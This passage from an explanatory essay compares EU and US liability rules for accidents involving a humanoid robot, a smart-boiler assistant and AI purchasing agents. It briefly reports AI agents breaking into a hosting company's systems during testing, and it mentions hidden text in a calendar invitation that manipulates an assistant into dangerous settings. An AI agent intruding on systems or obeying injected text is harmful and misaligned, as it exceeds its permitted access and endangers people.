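Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation. Authorities can fine a company under the AI Act, but the Act gives an injured person no right to damages. Van Sparrentak's comparison is slightly out of date, because the no-fault rule that applies to the charger will soon also apply to an AI system that burns someone.

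The remaining gap is clearer in the case that prompted much of the debate. In the summer of 2026, during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, says nobody is quite sure who is liable for such a break-in. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't settle the question, because it compensates only people, not companies, and a maker isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service.

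### Whether software is a product in the United States

American product-liability law is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, defines products as tangible goods but includes other things that people buy and use in a similar way. In 2023 two California judges reached different conclusions about whether social-media apps qualify. Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge, held that the apps weren't products, though families could sue for negligence. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge, examined the apps feature by feature and let some product claims proceed, including claims about weak parental controls.

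*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised this question about a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

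That ruling was preliminary, and Garcia would still have had to prove a defect. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no appeal court will rule on the question in this case. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law.

Conway's distinction probably helps victims of AI agents more than victims of bad advice. A command to a boiler is hard to describe as an idea, so a court that followed her reasoning could treat a dangerous command as a design defect. This dispute doesn't affect the humanoid, which is a tangible product under any definition.

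### Why an AI agent isn't a legal agent

An employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If AI agents counted as employees, the shop would automatically owe the receptionist €20,000. But in law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as only a tool of whoever uses it. The receptionist therefore has to show that the shop was careless or that a product was defective. European courts would start from a similar point, since AI systems aren't legal persons there either.

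Contract law is stricter on users. American statutes on electronic transactions let a program make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The shop may therefore have to pay the courier's fee even if no one proves it was at fault, yet owe nothing to the person burned by the bottle.

Treating AI as a tool also stops companies from blaming it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the supplier of AI software can sometimes be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a claim against Workday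 as an agent of the employers that used its screening software.

### The four cases under EU law

Suppose all four accidents happen in 2029, every product is new that year, and the AI requirements due in 2028 have taken effect on time. A question mark in the table means the answer is legally uncertain or depends on details of the product.

| Case | What had to be checked before use? | Who had to watch the system in use? | Who pays? |
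|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | The whole robot, by its maker; some AI safety parts by an outside body (?) | The employer; the maker, if the AI is high-risk (?) | The robot's maker, often after workplace insurance |
| Boiler | The boiler, by an outside body; the assistant's cybersecurity, by its maker or an outside body | The assistant's maker, for security flaws; nobody has a clear duty to watch the temperature | The assistant's maker, the boiler's maker or both (?) |
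| Courier | The agent, if it counts as a recruitment system (?) | The shop, if the agent counts as one (?) | The agent's maker (?); the shop, if careless |
| Laboratory | The chemical's hazards and label, by the laboratory; probably not the agent | Nobody has a general duty to watch the agent's orders | The agent's maker (?); the laboratory, if the product or label was defective |

The warehouse worker has the easiest claim. Dropping a crate during ordinary work is arguably an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume the robot was defective. If the fault lies in an AI model the maker built into the robot, the worker can claim from the maker, the model's developer or both, and each is liable for the full €20,000. In many countries workplace insurance pays first. German workers generally can't sue their employer over an accident at work, but the insurer can recover its costs from the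 robot's maker.

Good records would help, but machinery law requires the robot's safety data to be available for only one year, while liability law gives the worker three years to sue. A worker who spends the first year recovering could lose the best evidence.

In the boiler case, the assistant's maker can argue that a safe boiler would refuse a dangerous setting, while the boiler's maker can argue that the boiler received a valid command. The directive helps the guest because it requires courts to consider how connected products affect each other and lets the guest claim full compensation from either company if both are liable.

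The boiler's maker is liable for a fault in the assistant only if the assistant was within its control. Presenting the assistant as part of the boiler counts as control, but offering an API or even recommending certain brands doesn't. If the boiler's maker had no such control, the guest can still claim from the assistant's maker, since the software is a product in its own right.

If a stranger had caused the overheating through hidden text like that in the calendar-invitation study, the maker's liability would be much the same. A third party's attack doesn't reduce that liability when a weakness in the product made the attack possible. It is less certain whether the app would need a check before sale. EU consumer product law requires makers to consider a product's connections and learning functions, but lawyers disagree over whether it covers an app sold on its own.

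The receptionist's claim is the weakest. The courier did nothing careless, and the website supplied a service, which the directive doesn't cover. A claim against the agent's maker depends on whether the public is entitled to expect an AI agent to pass on a hazard warning. That seems a reasonable expectation when the warning is in the listing the agent used, but the receptionist has no standard to cite. A claim against the shop may be better. Under EU rules on dangerous goods, a business that sends a corrosive liquid by road generally has to classify, pack and label it, with some exemptions for small quantities. Those duties apply whether a clerk or an AI agent arranges the delivery.

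In the laboratory case, 50% acid isn't defective just because it burns. If the label gives the right strength and warnings, the laboratory has supplied what the customer ordered. The mistake was in the order. However, the directive also counts a "digital manufacturing file" as a product, meaning a file with the information automated machinery needs to make a tangible item. Lawmakers had 3D printing in mind, but a protocol that tells laboratory robots what to mix could fit the definition.

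It still isn't clear who would be the file's manufacturer. The agent wrote it, the maker developed the agent, and the technician's employer used the agent to produce it. The employer could also argue that it never put the file on the market. The technician would do better to argue that the agent itself was defective, since confusing 5% with 50% is the kind of error a maker could test for.

### A worker-protection rule in the courier case

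Before the accident, the strictest rules in the courier case may have come from employment policy. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, for self-employed work as well as ordinary jobs, because such systems can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights at work. An AI agent that compares couriers' ratings and picks one could fall into that category.

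The agent's provider has two ways to argue that it doesn't. First, the provider could say that the agent is a general assistant that nobody intended for recruitment. This would be hard to maintain if the provider advertises that the agent can hire help. If the provider doesn't advertise this, a shop that uses the agent to recruit might itself take on the provider's duties. Second, the provider could claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. That might work for an agent that always takes the lowest price, but probably not for one that profiles couriers by predicting their reliability from past work.

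High-risk status would help the receptionist more than its purpose suggests. The provider would have to assess risks to health and safety as well as unfairness to couriers. The shop would have to assign someone to oversee the agent, who might have noticed the warning. The agent would also have to keep logs, which would show whether it had read the listing.

The benefit in court is less certain. If the provider had ignored its risk-assessment duties, the receptionist could ask the court to presume a defect, but the presumption applies only when the broken rule was meant to protect against the damage that occurred. The provider could plausibly argue that the recruitment category exists to protect couriers from unfair treatment, while the receptionist could plausibly argue that the duty to assess risks covers everyone's health.

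The category also depends on how the shop's agent arranged the delivery, which has nothing to do with the leak. If the agent had booked a parcel company instead of choosing an individual courier, it wouldn't have recruited anyone, and this route to high-risk status would not apply, even though the bottle would have caused the same burn.

### Differences in hazard and differences in form

To separate the two, we can change the equipment and keep the hazard. If the shop's AI agent sends the bottle by delivery robot, machinery law applies to the robot and the recruitment category doesn't apply to the agent. The cleaner is still no less corrosive, and the bottle no less likely to leak. If technicians in the laboratory case mixed the acid by hand, machinery law would have no mixing robots to cover, but the order would still be wrong by a factor of ten.

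Some of the differences in the table follow from the hazard. When the humanoid loses its grip, nobody has time to intervene, and its maker can test the hands with real crates before sale. An outside body checks the boiler because a faulty gas appliance can explode or poison people, whether or not it uses AI. In the courier and laboratory cases, other people handle the goods and could notice a missing label or a strange order. That is a good reason not to require the same physical tests for an AI agent as for a robot.

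It doesn't explain why only the robot's maker must think about foreseeable errors. The maker's risk assessment must cover the possibility that the humanoid's AI confuses 5 kilograms with 50, but probably no EU law requires anyone to consider before sale whether the purchasing agent might confuse 5% with 50%. Both errors could have the same cause in the same underlying model, and either could harm someone.

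The rules on records also depend mainly on form. Investigators would need to know what the AI system did in all four cases, but only the robot clearly has to keep safety records. The agent in the courier case has to keep them only if it is a recruitment system. A duty to log physical orders and commands would add little burden for software, which usually keeps some logs already, and would make the compensation rules more useful.

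Compensation law depends least on whether a system has a body. The main remaining difference is how easy it is to prove a malfunction, which comes more from familiarity with the type of failure than from movement. Most people can recognise a falling crate or scalding tap water as a malfunction, but a court would find it harder to decide whether a bad order was one. Published standards for AI agents would narrow that difference, even if agents never had to pass a machinery-style inspection.

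### The courier case with an access rule

An access rule would apply to the website the shop's AI agent used to hire the courier. The rule might require the website to identify its customers, ask what each delivery contains and refuse hazardous goods unless the courier is qualified to carry them.

When the agent posts the job, it has to describe the bottle. If it copies the warning from the listing, the website rejects the job and the receptionist isn't hurt. If it writes "cleaning product", the website could require the product's safety information. An agent could still give a false answer, so couriers would need the right to refuse an unlabelled container and still be paid. If the website had skipped the check, the receptionist would have a known company to sue for negligence. The rule would work the same way if a person had posted the job.

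Customers with harmless parcels would bear most of the cost. Suppose the website handles 100,000 deliveries a year, ten of which contain an undeclared hazard. A two-minute declaration for each delivery would take customers about 3,300 hours a year in total, worth €83,000 at €25 an hour. If it stopped half of the dangerous parcels, and one in ten of those would have burned someone, it would prevent one injury every two years. That is about €167,000 per injury prevented, more than eight times the receptionist's losses, although these figures leave out pain and the chance of something worse.

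A narrower rule that required asking only about liquids and powders would cut the cost sharply, to about €8,300 per injury, if only one delivery in 20 contained them and those deliveries included all the dangerous ones. But it would be easier to evade and would miss dangerous solid objects, such as damaged batteries.

Declarations would also reduce privacy, since the website's operator would learn who is sending medicines, legal papers or gifts to whom. EU law forbids governments from making online platforms monitor everything their users post. That ban probably allows a required question on a delivery form but not a duty to search every message for signs of danger.

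It would be hard to decide which services the rule should cover. A website built for hiring couriers is an obvious access point, but a shop's AI agent could also use a classified-advertising site, a neighbourhood messaging group or the telephone. A rule that covered all of these would burden services that people mostly use for other purposes, such as selling furniture or finding lost pets, but careless or malicious users would have a reason to go elsewhere if it covered only specialist marketplaces. If they did, the duties on senders of dangerous goods would still apply, but nobody would have to check the bottle before the courier collected it.
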